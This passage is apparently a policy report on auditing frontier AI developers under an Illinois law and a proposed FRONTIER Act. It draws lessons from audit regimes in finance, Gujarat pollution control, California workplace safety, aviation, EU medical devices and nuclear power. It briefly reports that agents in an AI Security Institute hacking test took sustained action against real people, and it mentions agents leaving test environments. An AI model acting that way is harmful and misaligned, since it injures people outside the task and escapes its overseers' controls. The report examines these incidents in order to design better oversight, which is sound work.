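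Independence from clients is harder to arrange. In other fields, auditors often worry when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. A firm that audited only frontier developers would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to stay under 15%, and there may be only five to eight such developers. A firm with enough other business could easily stay under 15%, but it may have other ties to developers. Accenture, for instance, announced a joint business group with Anthropic in December 2025 to help large companies adopt Anthropic's models.

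METR accepts no funding from AI companies, though it uses a significant amount of free computing power from them. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. Its independence is therefore better protected than that of a firm that depends on audit fees, but it still needs companies to give it access. This need affected the *Frontier Risk Report*, as it did the Hugging Face investigation. METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

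Auditors who spend a long time inside a company may also lose their independence. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that giving evaluators desks alongside employees is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". She may be right, but auditors who visit for a week will miss most of what AAL-2 is meant to catch. Replacing some of the team every year would be a sensible compromise.

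Auditors who run dangerous tests must also contain them. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute disclosed that agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests and could not resume most testing until the end of September, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). If one of the world's best-funded testers needed weeks to repair its controls, a new audit firm should not run such tests on its own network.

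Standards exist for some parts of an audit. METR (2025) describes STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, and AEF-1, which covers evaluators' independence, access and transparency. AEF-1 forbids payment that depends on the result. The standards help readers understand what an evaluator did, but don't establish how much evidence is enough.

There are no agreed technical standards yet for auditing frontier developers. In October 2026, the AI Security Institute was still offering, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), to help establish good practice that "could later inform formal technical standards". Accreditation of auditors is at an even earlier stage. Brundage and colleagues propose a programme to certify auditors and a separate body to inspect their work, sometimes by having a second auditor repeat it. California's planned registry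 would show who offers audits but would not ensure that they are competent.

### Enough for Illinois in January 2028?

There will probably be enough auditors for what Illinois requires. The law requires a compliance audit, which mostly concerns claims auditors can already verify, and it covers only a handful of companies. It also sets no deadline for the auditors' reports, so the same specialists could work for several developers in turn during 2028. Large accounting or consulting firms will most likely lead the audits and hire people from organisations like METR and SecureBio for the technical parts.

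Competition for those specialists could upset this. Anthropic says that signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, so the voluntary work may grow just as the compulsory work begins. The Illinois ban on financial interests may also exclude some specialists. The act doesn't make clear whether free computing from a developer counts as a financial interest, and it would help if the state clarified this before 2028.

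Audit quality is a bigger worry than the number of auditors. Because Illinois sets no assurance level, a developer could choose a quick audit that relies heavily on the developer's own statements, and most readers would have trouble telling it from a thorough one. AAL-2 would be a realistic standard for the largest companies by 2028, given what METR has already done with their cooperation. Illinois could get much of the benefit without new technical standards by requiring each auditor to state how long it spent, which records it checked itself, and which of the company's statements it accepted without checking.

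Assessing whether the safeguards are good enough would require more experts, as well as methods that different auditors accept. Neither is likely to be available for every large developer by January 2028.

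## What compulsory audits have done in finance

Since the 1930s, American law has required companies that sell shares to the public to hire outside auditors. Supporters of AI audits cite finance more than any other field, partly because it has long had the same awkward arrangement, in which the company chooses and pays its auditor. The history of financial auditing suggests that audits work better when someone also checks the auditors, and that governments can lose interest in doing so.

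### The first audit laws

American share prices fell by almost 90% between September 1929 and July 1932. Congress partly blamed companies that had sold shares using misleading accounts, or none. The Securities Act of 1933 required companies selling new securities to the public to have an independent accountant certify their accounts. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which could demand audited accounts every year from companies listed on an exchange.

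Congress considered having government officials do the audits. At a Senate hearing in 1933, Senator Alben Barkley asked Arthur Carter, head of the New York accountants' society, who audited the auditors. Carter replied, "Our conscience." Congress left the audits to private firms, and for almost seventy years no public body routinely inspected their work.

In 1933 the accounting profession already existed, and most large listed companies used auditors. But many of its standards came later, usually after a scandal. In 1938 investigators found that McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, had invented about $19 million of its $87 million in assets. Its auditors had checked the paperwork without counting the inventory or writing to the supposed customers. The profession then made both checks routine, but didn't adopt a general set of auditing standards until the late 1940s. So the trade associations'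 complaint that AI auditors have no accepted standards would have partly applied to finance when audits became compulsory, although accountants at least agreed on how to keep books.

### Enron and the inspection of auditors

Enron, a Texas energy company that hid debts in partnerships it controlled, collapsed in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Andersen staff destroyed Enron documents, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. That month WorldCom, a telephone company that Andersen also audited, admitted to hiding $3.8 billion of expenses. The Supreme Court overturned Andersen's conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had lost its clients.

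Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act that July. *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* describes how the act replaced peer review among audit firms with inspections by a public body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years, and publishes a report on each inspection. Fees on public companies and brokers fund the board.

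The act also banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, made the lead partner on each audit step aside after five years, and gave independent directors the job of hiring the auditor. Section 404 required managers to assess their company's internal controls, the procedures it uses to prevent errors and fraud in its accounts. The auditor also had to give an opinion on these controls. This is the part of financial auditing closest to the Illinois AI audit, because the auditor judges whether a company's procedures work.

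### When leniency pays

Suppose a client will leave if its auditor reports a problem. Let V be the profit the auditor expects from keeping the client, p the chance that someone later discovers the auditor's leniency, and L the cost of discovery in fines, lawsuits and lost business. Leniency pays when:

V > p × L

If the audit earns $1 million a year in profit and the auditor expects to keep the client for another ten years, V is $10 million, ignoring interest. If discovery would cost $100 million but has only a 5% chance, the expected penalty is $5 million, so the auditor gains by keeping quiet. Inspection, rotation and assignment each change that result:

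| Arrangement | V | p × L | Does leniency pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client can keep its auditor indefinitely | $10 million | $5 million | Yes |
| Inspections raise the chance of discovery to 15% | $10 million | $15 million | No |
| The audit firm must leave after five years | At most $4 million | $5 million | No |
| A public body assigns the auditor | $0 | $5 million | No |

Rotation also raises p, since the next auditor will look at the same books, but a newcomer may miss things that an experienced auditor would notice. The length of the term matters too. The European Union generally makes large listed companies change audit firms after ten years, and with these numbers leniency would still be profitable during the first four years. Sarbanes-Oxley requires only the partner to rotate, so the firm has as much to lose as before.

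Assigning auditors to companies, instead of letting companies choose them, removes the auditors' reason to please the client. Economists tested this as part of a package of changes for pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. But assignment doesn't make auditors work hard. If a careful audit costs $300,000 more than a careless one, the auditor will do the careless one unless the expected penalty for it is more than $300,000.

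The Enron case shows a gap in the formula. The fees Enron paid were well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion, so the firm had good reason to be strict. But the partners whose careers depended on Enron had a reason to be lenient. A penalty on the firm may not be enough to deter the people who decide what goes in the report.

Illinois has left p × L low for its AI auditors. Nobody will routinely inspect their work, and the act sets no penalty for careless audits, so the main deterrents are damage to their reputation and the possibility of a lawsuit. Even a fairly small V could outweigh those.

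### What the studies found

Section 404 first applied to American companies whose publicly held shares were worth at least $75 million, while smaller ones could delay complying. *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) compared companies just above and just below this cut-off. These should be much alike, so any sudden difference between them probably comes from the rule. The paper found that Section 404 made companies report their earnings more cautiously but was costly, and that on balance compliance lowered the market value of small firms. A working paper that used the same threshold, quoted on the blog of the forensic accountants Sequence Inc., found that the rule had effectively doubled audit fees.

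To avoid the rule, some firms near the cut-off temporarily held down their market value in the quarters that determined whether it applied to them, partly by making their earnings look worse, according to *A study of firms surrounding the threshold of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Compliance*. Companies with powerful chief executives were more likely to do this. In 2010 Congress exempted the smallest companies from the auditor's part of Section 404, after years of complaints that the cost would drive them off the stock market or stop them joining it (Agulnik, 2010, *Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404's Effect on Financial Reporting Quality*).

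The AI laws avoid most of the cost problem by exempting small companies, but a company near the threshold could still try to stay under it. Illinois counts revenue over one calendar year, so such a company could delay a large contract until January. The FRONTIER Act's 36-month test would be harder to manipulate.

The evidence on inspecting auditors is more encouraging. Some foreign governments did not let the PCAOB inspect auditors on their territory, even when those auditors had clients listed in the United States. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared auditors that the board could inspect with those it couldn't. The auditors open to inspection did better audits. They warned more often that a client might fail, reported more weaknesses in controls, and had clients that manipulated their earnings less. Countries that admit foreign inspectors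 may also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't prove that inspection caused the difference.

*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2015) reports that when inspectors found more deficiencies in an audit firm's audits of internal controls, the firm went on to issue more adverse opinions to clients that deserved them. Its fees also rose. The published version compares changes within each firm over time and allows for changes that affected all firms in a given year, so the results are less likely to reflect only that some firms are stricter than others.

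Inspections can also improve audits that the inspectors do not review. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied companies from 55 countries that were not listed in the United States but whose auditors were subject to PCAOB inspection because of other clients. After an auditor's first inspection, its audits of these companies improved too.

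That effect has limits. *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort* examined the checks that audit firms run on their own staff. Teams could often guess which of their audits the firm would inspect, and they put extra effort into those. Once they got a good rating, they went back to their usual effort. A state inspecting AI auditors would do well to choose some audits at random and without warning.

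*Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* found that investors reacted more strongly to companies' earnings news once the PCAOB's regime applied, presumably because they trusted the figures more. These studies mostly measure things that should accompany better audits, and their results agree. None of them counts the frauds that inspections prevented, which nobody can observe directly.

### Credit ratings before 2008

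An AI verifier that judges whether safeguards are adequate has to estimate a future risk. Credit rating agencies make similar estimates. Before 2008 their income came largely from the companies whose securities they rated, and the SEC had recognised the leading agencies. Financial rules treated highly rated securities favourably, so issuers badly needed top ratings.

Many of the least accurate ratings went to collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). To make one, a bank pools loans or bonds and cuts the pool into slices. The safest slice is repaid first and gets the highest rating, AAA. A bigger AAA slice makes the deal more profitable for the issuer, because investors accept a lower return on debt they believe is safe. If an agency's model supports a $700 million AAA slice in a $1 billion deal but the agency allows $750 million, investors pay the price of safe debt for $50 million of riskier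 debt.

Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, analysed 916 CDOs and found that a leading agency often made the AAA slice larger than its main model supported. The usual explanations did not account for these increases, which were biggest for the deals with the smallest AAA slices under the model. If the agency had good reasons to depart from its model, the adjustments should have made its ratings more accurate, but the deals with the biggest increases later suffered the worst downgrades.

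The agency's staff also did not all apply the same tests. If the people who issued new ratings had used the procedures of the colleagues who later monitored those ratings, about a fifth of CDOs would have had at least one AAA slice that failed the agency's key criteria. Official recognition did not stop the agencies from being generous, and their record is a bad precedent for letting a developer pick a verifier whose methods leave a lot of room for judgement.

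### Clean opinions at Wirecard

EY, one of the Big Four accounting firms, audited the German payments company Wirecard for about a decade and approved its accounts every year up to 2018. Those accounts eventually included €1.9 billion that Wirecard said trustees in Asia were holding for it. The Financial Times published evidence of fraud. Germany's financial regulator responded in 2019 by temporarily banning bets against Wirecard's shares and filing a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists.

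KPMG, which Wirecard hired for a special review, reported in April 2020 that it could not verify much of the company's Asian business. That June, two Philippine banks said that documents purporting to show €1.9 billion of Wirecard's money were forgeries. EY, the company's auditor, refused to sign the 2019 accounts, and Wirecard admitted that the money probably did not exist and filed for insolvency.

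The Financial Times reported that for three years EY had not asked the Singapore bank that supposedly held large sums for Wirecard to confirm the balance. EY had relied instead on documents from the trustee and from Wirecard itself. Asking the bank is one of the most basic steps in an audit, so more advanced standards would not have helped.

In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and banned it for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest companies. The fine was too small to change a large firm's behaviour, but the ban, the loss of clients and the investors' lawsuits cost EY much more. Germany also ended an exception that let companies keep the same auditor for more than ten years.

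A safety auditor who accepts test logs that the developer has chosen makes the same mistake as EY. At a minimum, the auditor should pull the logs from the system that recorded them.

### What happened to the auditors' inspector

The PCAOB's best-known figure is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor signed without enough evidence to support its opinion. Jha (2026), in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*, gives the latest rates, based on parts of 780 audits:

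| Audit firms | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
| Big Four in the US | 20% | 8% |
| Unaffiliated US firms with over 100 listed clients | 52% | 18% |
| Smaller unaffiliated US firms | 53% | 32% |
| Foreign members of the global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other foreign firms | 76% | 58% |

These rates don't describe the average audit. The PCAOB picks most audits for inspection because they look risky (Ho and Flook, 2026, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*). A deficient audit also doesn't necessarily mean that the accounts are wrong, according to the board's report on Deloitte, which found deficiencies in three of 64 audits (PCAOB, 2026). The industry's Center for Audit Quality, in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), counts one restatement among the 312 audits inspected at the six largest firms, although inspectors faulted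 about 39 of them. That is somewhat reassuring, but where auditors didn't check, the accounts may have been right only by luck.

The Big Four's improvement may not be real. EY's rate fell from 37% in 2023 to 28% and then 5%, which the firm attributes to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, puts the odds that chance alone explains the Big Four's fall at 1 in 14,000. He calculates that the earlier trend would have brought their rate down to only 14% or 17%, and he suspects that the board or the SEC removed findings that the inspectors had proposed.

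Kramer admits that this is speculation, because the law keeps the process secret. Rates at many smaller firms fell sharply too, which could mean either better audits or softer inspections everywhere. The slight rise among foreign members of the global networks fits neither explanation very well. The dispute makes the rates harder to interpret, since a fall to 8% that would have suggested better audits a few years ago might now reflect weaker inspections.

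The suspicion comes from Washington's actions against the PCAOB. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that would have abolished the board and moved its work to the SEC. The clause was dropped in June after the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that it broke the rules for such bills, according to TXCPA's *Saved by the Byrd Rule* (2025). Canadian Accountant reports that the board's chair, Erica Williams, left in July, apparently at the request of the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins.

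Enforcement then dropped. In 2025 the board concluded 28 auditing cases before Williams left, about four a month, and five under her temporary successor, about one a month, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026). The SEC cut the board's 2026 budget by 9.4% to $362.1 million and the chair's pay by 52% (Thomson Reuters, *SEC approves PCAOB’s 2026 budget with major cuts to spending*). The board has adopted a $350 million budget for 2027, which the SEC must still approve (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

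Atkins defended the 2026 cut in his *Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget* as a first step toward returning the board to its core mission, and said he still wanted better audits. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, wants inspectors to use audit firms' own internal assessments to find risky audits, which he says could let them inspect more (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program*, 2026). This might save time, but it also gives the firms some influence over where inspectors look. The board has also proposed dropping a rule that the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August it planned to close the office that handles investors' concerns (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

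None of this required Congress to repeal the audit mandate. In the earlier example, inspections raised the chance of discovery to 15%, which made leniency unprofitable. If weaker inspections brought that chance back down to 8%, the expected penalty would be $8 million, less than the $10 million from keeping the client, and leniency would be profitable again even though the law had not changed.

### What carries over to AI

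The incentive problem is almost the same for AI, and may be worse because there will be so few auditors. After Andersen's collapse left four giant accounting firms, officials had good reason to avoid destroying another. In 2005 prosecutors settled with KPMG over illegal tax shelters for $456 million instead of putting the firm on trial. If only three firms could audit frontier developers, a threat to ban one of them would be hard to believe. Unannounced inspections and fines on both the firm and the individuals who sign its audits would be more credible.

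Financial auditors now have settled standards and a common unit, money, while AI auditors have neither. If a company overstates its revenue by $3 million and understates its costs by $2 million, it has overstated its profit by $5 million. If the true profit is $200 million, the error is 2.5%, below the 5% that auditors often use as a rough guide to what matters. A safety auditor who finds one skipped biology test and a gap in the monitoring of agents can't add them together. The Illinois auditor must still decide whether the company "substantially complied". Readers would learn more from a separate published result for each claim than from that single verdict.

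Much of the evidence for a company's accounts also exists in other organizations' records, such as those of its bank and customers. EY, Wirecard's auditor, could have discovered that money was missing by writing to its bank. There may be no outside record of a safety test that an AI developer ran on its own computers. A cloud provider's bills could confirm how much computing power the developer used, and an outside laboratory could confirm its own results, but the developer holds most of the other evidence.

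False accounts also tend to be exposed eventually, because a company can't pay its bills with invented money. A false claim about safeguards may go undetected for years if nobody attacks the safeguards. This makes it harder for AI auditors to learn from their mistakes the way accountants learned from the McKesson & Robbins fraud to count inventory.

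## What outside inspection has done in aviation, medicine, industry and nuclear power

Most studies of financial audits compare companies or countries that may differ in other ways. The evidence about factories is better because two studies used random assignment, as drug trials do. One changed how private pollution auditors in India were hired and paid. The other followed Californian workplaces that government safety inspectors had picked at random.

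### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the state regulator. An audit firm could serve the same factory for only three years in a row and could lose its certificate for a false report. But the factory chose and paid its auditor, and hardly anyone checked the auditor's work.

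Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, roughly $480 at the time. Properly auditing a textile plant, the most common kind of factory in the study, would have cost the auditor about 40,000 rupees. An honest auditor would have lost money, and many auditors evidently weren't taking all the samples.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. They took all 473 factories subject to these audits in two industrial regions and chose about half at random. For those factories, in 2009 and 2010:

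- The researchers assigned the auditor at random.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

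The researchers also had some readings repeated at factories that stayed in the old system. Auditors there reported that 7% of factories put out more soot and dust than the law allowed, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Most of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, presumably because much lower readings would have attracted more attention.

Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit under the old system and about 5% under the new one. These figures compare two groups of factories in the same season, so a general improvement over time can't explain the gap. The auditors' character can't explain it either, because some audit firms worked in both groups at once and reported more honestly under the new rules.

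The factories responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, factories in the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than those in the old one (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution at the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues note that the regulator saves its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, so those factories had the most to fear from an honest report. The size of the effect is uncertain because a few very dirty factories in the old system account for part of it. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the difference shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

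The experiment can't separate the effects of the four changes, because every factory in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, so the bonus probably helped. The researchers argue that the other changes would be weak alone. An auditor who faces re-checks but still needs factories to hire it has a reason to seem lenient, and an auditor whom the state assigns but pays too little will still skip the samples. Together, the changes gave auditors less to gain from pleasing a client and a greater chance of being caught, the same two factors that financial auditors weigh.

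Two conditions helped the experiment succeed. The researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves, whereas a permanent scheme would need a levy or a budget. The regulator was also willing to punish factories, and in the year before the study it had cut off the water or electricity of about one in ten. Honest reports would probably have changed very little if the regulator had never acted on them. Gujarat's regulator later adopted random assignment for its own audits.

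The 20% re-check would need some adjustment for AI. Illinois will have perhaps eight audits a year, so re-checking a fifth of them would leave most auditors without a re-check. It would be better to repeat a fifth of the checks within every audit, so that each auditor knew someone would re-check part of its work but not which part.

### Safety inspectors in California

Governments can also send their own inspectors. From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen.

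Levine (2012) told a House subcommittee that the inspected firms went on to have 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs. The improvement seemed to last at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied. It saved each firm an average of about $6,600 a year in workers' compensation costs alone.

Levine found no sign that the inspections cost jobs or drove firms out of business. The estimate for total pay was fairly precise, with a 95% confidence interval from a 2% fall to a 3% rise. The interval for sales was wider, from an 8.4% fall to an 8.8% rise, so the study doesn't rule out a serious loss. Opponents of inspection could fairly say that failing to detect harm doesn't prove there was none, but they would find it harder to argue from this study that inspections cripple firms.

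The researchers counted injuries from insurance claims, not from the logs that firms keep for the safety agency. Inspectors often make firms keep fuller logs, so injuries can appear to rise after an inspection. Similarly, if AI developers report more incidents after the Illinois audits begin, the most likely reason may be that auditors have made them record more of them.

The California result is encouraging for government inspection, but it applies only partly to AI. The firms were small and had one site each, and the inspectors enforced an established safety code. Injuries were also common enough to count, unlike AI catastrophes, though researchers could count milder AI failures, such as agents leaving their test environments.

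### Emissions tests and the customer who wants a pass

New York State lets car owners choose which licensed garage tests their car's emissions, and fixes the price of the test. Garages can't compete on price, but they can attract customers by passing cars that should fail. They make their profit later, when owners return for repairs. Failing a car made the owner 11% less likely to come back for the next year's test.

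*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million of these tests at 11,423 garages and other testing stations. For each extra competitor within a fifth of a mile, a station passed about one more in every 100 cars that should have failed. Nearby competitors had no such effect on stations that tested only the fleets of organisations such as the police or a university, and so had no customers to lose.

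Newly opened stations, which badly needed customers, responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones. This is a problem for a regulatory market, in which new verifiers enter and compete to do the job better. A new AI verifier with no clients would have the same reason to be lenient as a new station.

Competition had almost no effect on cars built from 2001 onwards. The state let older cars take the test with up to two onboard self-checks incomplete, but allowed newer cars only one, which made it harder for a mechanic to erase a fault just before the test. This is a good argument for using logs in AI audits that a developer can't alter without leaving a trace, because they would reduce leniency even without a change in who hires the auditor.

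The study wasn't an experiment, so busy areas could differ from quiet ones in ways the researchers missed, though the results from the fleet stations make that less likely. The effect of each competitor was also small, but it persisted even though the state supervised the stations. In 2010 the state audited every station at least once, sometimes undercover, and suspended or revoked 175 licences.

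Competition can improve a service when customers want it done well, but a car owner having a car inspected mostly wants a pass. An AI developer would want to know about a danger that could ruin it, but in the week before a launch it probably wants a pass much as the car owner does.

### Boeing staff who certified for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new American airliner, but it has never had enough engineers to check every part, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to check designs on its behalf. They apply the FAA's rules, but the company pays and promotes them. Before the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing had about 1,500 employees in such a unit and picked them itself. An FAA office with a few dozen staff oversaw them.

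Delegating checks has a better record than one might expect. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no American passenger airline had an accident that killed more than one passenger. Delegation also means that people who know the aircraft do the checks.

The 737 MAX exposed this weakness. Boeing had added software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. During development, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful and let it act at low speeds. The FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to know didn't learn of the change, and they agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

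By then the FAA had delegated most of the aircraft's certification work to Boeing's unit. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of the authorised employees who replied perceived potential "undue pressure". But lack of independence was only part of the problem. Even an honest official or AI auditor can't question a change that nobody has told them about.

Congress kept delegation but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA now approves the individual members of these units and assigns its own advisers to them. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about new safety-critical features, and the agency must review those features itself before it can delegate work on them. The act also penalises managers who interfere with the authorised staff.

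The pressure continued after the reform. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because Boeing workers had not refitted four bolts. The new rules on design approval could hardly have caught this manufacturing error, but federal accident investigators blamed weak FAA oversight as well as Boeing. The FAA capped production of the 737 MAX at 38 a month and put more inspectors in the factories.

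In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million against Boeing. Among other things, it alleged that an employee had pressed a member of the authorised unit to sign off a 737 MAX that the member had found non-compliant, so that Boeing could keep to its delivery schedule. Congress had acted to prevent such pressure about three years before it allegedly occurred.

That same month the FAA gave Boeing back some of its authority to issue the final safety certificate for each finished 737 MAX and 787. Boeing and the FAA would issue the certificates in alternate weeks. This is a sensible way to restore trust, since the FAA can compare what Boeing's staff find with what its own inspectors find on the same production line. A state could do something similar with AI auditors by having officials or a second firm do every other review.

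### Europe's private certifiers of medical devices

In the European Union, a company that wants to sell an implant or another risky medical device needs a certificate from a "notified body". These bodies are mostly private firms that national governments approve and supervise. The manufacturer chooses and pays the body, which can be from any member state. This is probably the existing system closest to the FRONTIER Act's plan for licensed AI verifiers.

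Its worst known failure involved breast implants from a French company, Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). The German firm TÜV Rheinland certified PIP's quality system from 1997 and visited regularly. Meanwhile, PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone. PIP knew when the auditors were coming, and its staff hid the evidence beforehand. The auditors studied the paperwork but did not test the implants.

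French government inspectors found the industrial silicone in March 2010, after surgeons had reported unusual numbers of ruptures. By then about 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants. An auditor who compared the company's purchases of approved gel with its sales of implants would probably have noticed a shortfall years earlier.

TÜV said PIP had deceived it too. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the old rules gave notified bodies no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, although they had to act on signs that a device might not comply. A Paris appeals court found TÜV negligent in 2021, so the women waited more than a decade after the discovery to learn whether the certifier owed them anything.

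Letting manufacturers choose their certifier also caused trouble. In 2012 undercover reporters from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* posed as the makers of an imaginary hip implant with the same design flaws as a real one that its maker had recalled. They found a Czech notified body willing to approve it, and approval from one such body was enough to sell a device throughout the European market.

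The EU replaced its medical device rules in 2017. Every notified body had to apply for approval again, and experts from other countries and the European Commission helped assess each one. Notified bodies must now visit each manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years, but manufacturers still choose and pay the body that inspects them.

At the end of May 2019, two years after the regulation entered into force, only two bodies had approval under the new tests. The EU postponed the main start date by a year, to May 2021, because of the pandemic, but the queue for certificates kept growing. By October 2022 manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications under the new rules, and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. In March 2023 the EU moved the deadline for existing devices from May 2024 to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk.

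As a result, thousands of devices stayed on sale under certificates from the weaker system. Taking them off sale would have been worse in the short run, because hospitals could have lost devices they needed. Illinois risks a milder version of this problem, because it needs only a few audits a year, whereas the EU needed certificates for a vast range of products. The FRONTIER Act is closer to the European case, because its toughest checks also have to wait for licences.

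### Nuclear inspectors who stay, and operators who inspect each other

A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, then expanded its recent programme of stationing inspectors full-time at nuclear plants. Most sites have at least two inspectors, who have an office at the plant, can go almost anywhere without notice, and follow its operation daily. The NRC moves them to another site after at most seven years so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect.

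Operators pay for most of this through compulsory fees. They can't pick their inspectors, though, or withhold the money after a bad report.

In December 1979 the operators also set up their own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). About every two years it sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other operators to watch how people work. The team compares the plant with the best in the industry, a higher standard than the legal minimum. INPO grades the plant but keeps its report confidential. Each chief executive hears, in front of the others, how their plants compare, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums.

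Operators accepted the NRC's inspectors because they couldn't run a reactor without its licence. They accepted INPO partly because a second accident anywhere might have turned the public against every reactor, and because federal law makes all operators share the cost of a very large one. They also hoped that policing themselves would spare them some regulation. They could be open with each other because most American electricity companies were then local monopolies that didn't compete.

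INPO had the most influence when the NRC backed it. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much success. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's directors a blunt account of how the company was managed, and the two top executives soon left.

Both kinds of inspection did not prevent a near miss at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving about a centimetre of steel lining to hold in the pressure. NRC staff had wanted the plant to stop for an inspection by the end of 2001, but the agency agreed to let it run until February, even though its inspectors didn't depend on the company for their pay or their jobs. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that a wish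 to limit the owner's costs had heavily influenced that decision.

American reactors improved over these decades. They produced less than 60% of their maximum output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s, which is hard to do with badly run plants. Nobody can say how much either inspectorate contributed to the improvement, because operators also had strong financial reasons to keep their reactors running.

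California's proposed ASSURE Act borrows the idea of evaluators who stay inside the company. An AI version of INPO looks harder to build. Developers have some reason to care about each other's conduct, because an accident at one can bring new rules for all of them, as happened in the summer of 2026. But they don't have to share the cost of each other's accidents, and they compete for the same customers and staff, so few would let a rival's engineers watch them work for two weeks.

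### Who chooses, who pays and who re-checks

Company funding undermined inspections most when the company could also choose the inspector. Nuclear operators fund their inspectors but don't control them, whereas the breast-implant maker PIP could have switched to another certifier. An independent inspector also needs someone to repeat part of its work and a regulator that acts on its findings.

| Scheme | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | Who re-checks | What can follow a failure |
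|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The factory | The factory | Almost nobody | The auditor can lose its certificate, but rarely had reason to worry |
| Gujarat, new system | The researchers, at random | A central pool | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings | Inaccurate auditors earn less, and the regulator punishes dirty factories |
| Boeing's unit before 2020 | Boeing | Boeing | A small FAA office | The FAA can ground the aircraft |
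| Notified bodies in PIP's time | The manufacturer | The manufacturer | National authorities, lightly | Lawsuits, years later |
| Resident nuclear inspectors | The NRC | Operators, through compulsory fees | NRC managers, with INPO looking separately | The NRC can fine the operator or shut the plant |
| Illinois AI audit | The developer | The developer | Nobody | The state can sue the developer, but careless auditing carries no penalty |
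| FRONTIER Act verifier | The developer, from licensed firms | The developer | Another verifier, if officials order it | The verifier can lose its licence, and officials can suspend a model if danger is imminent |

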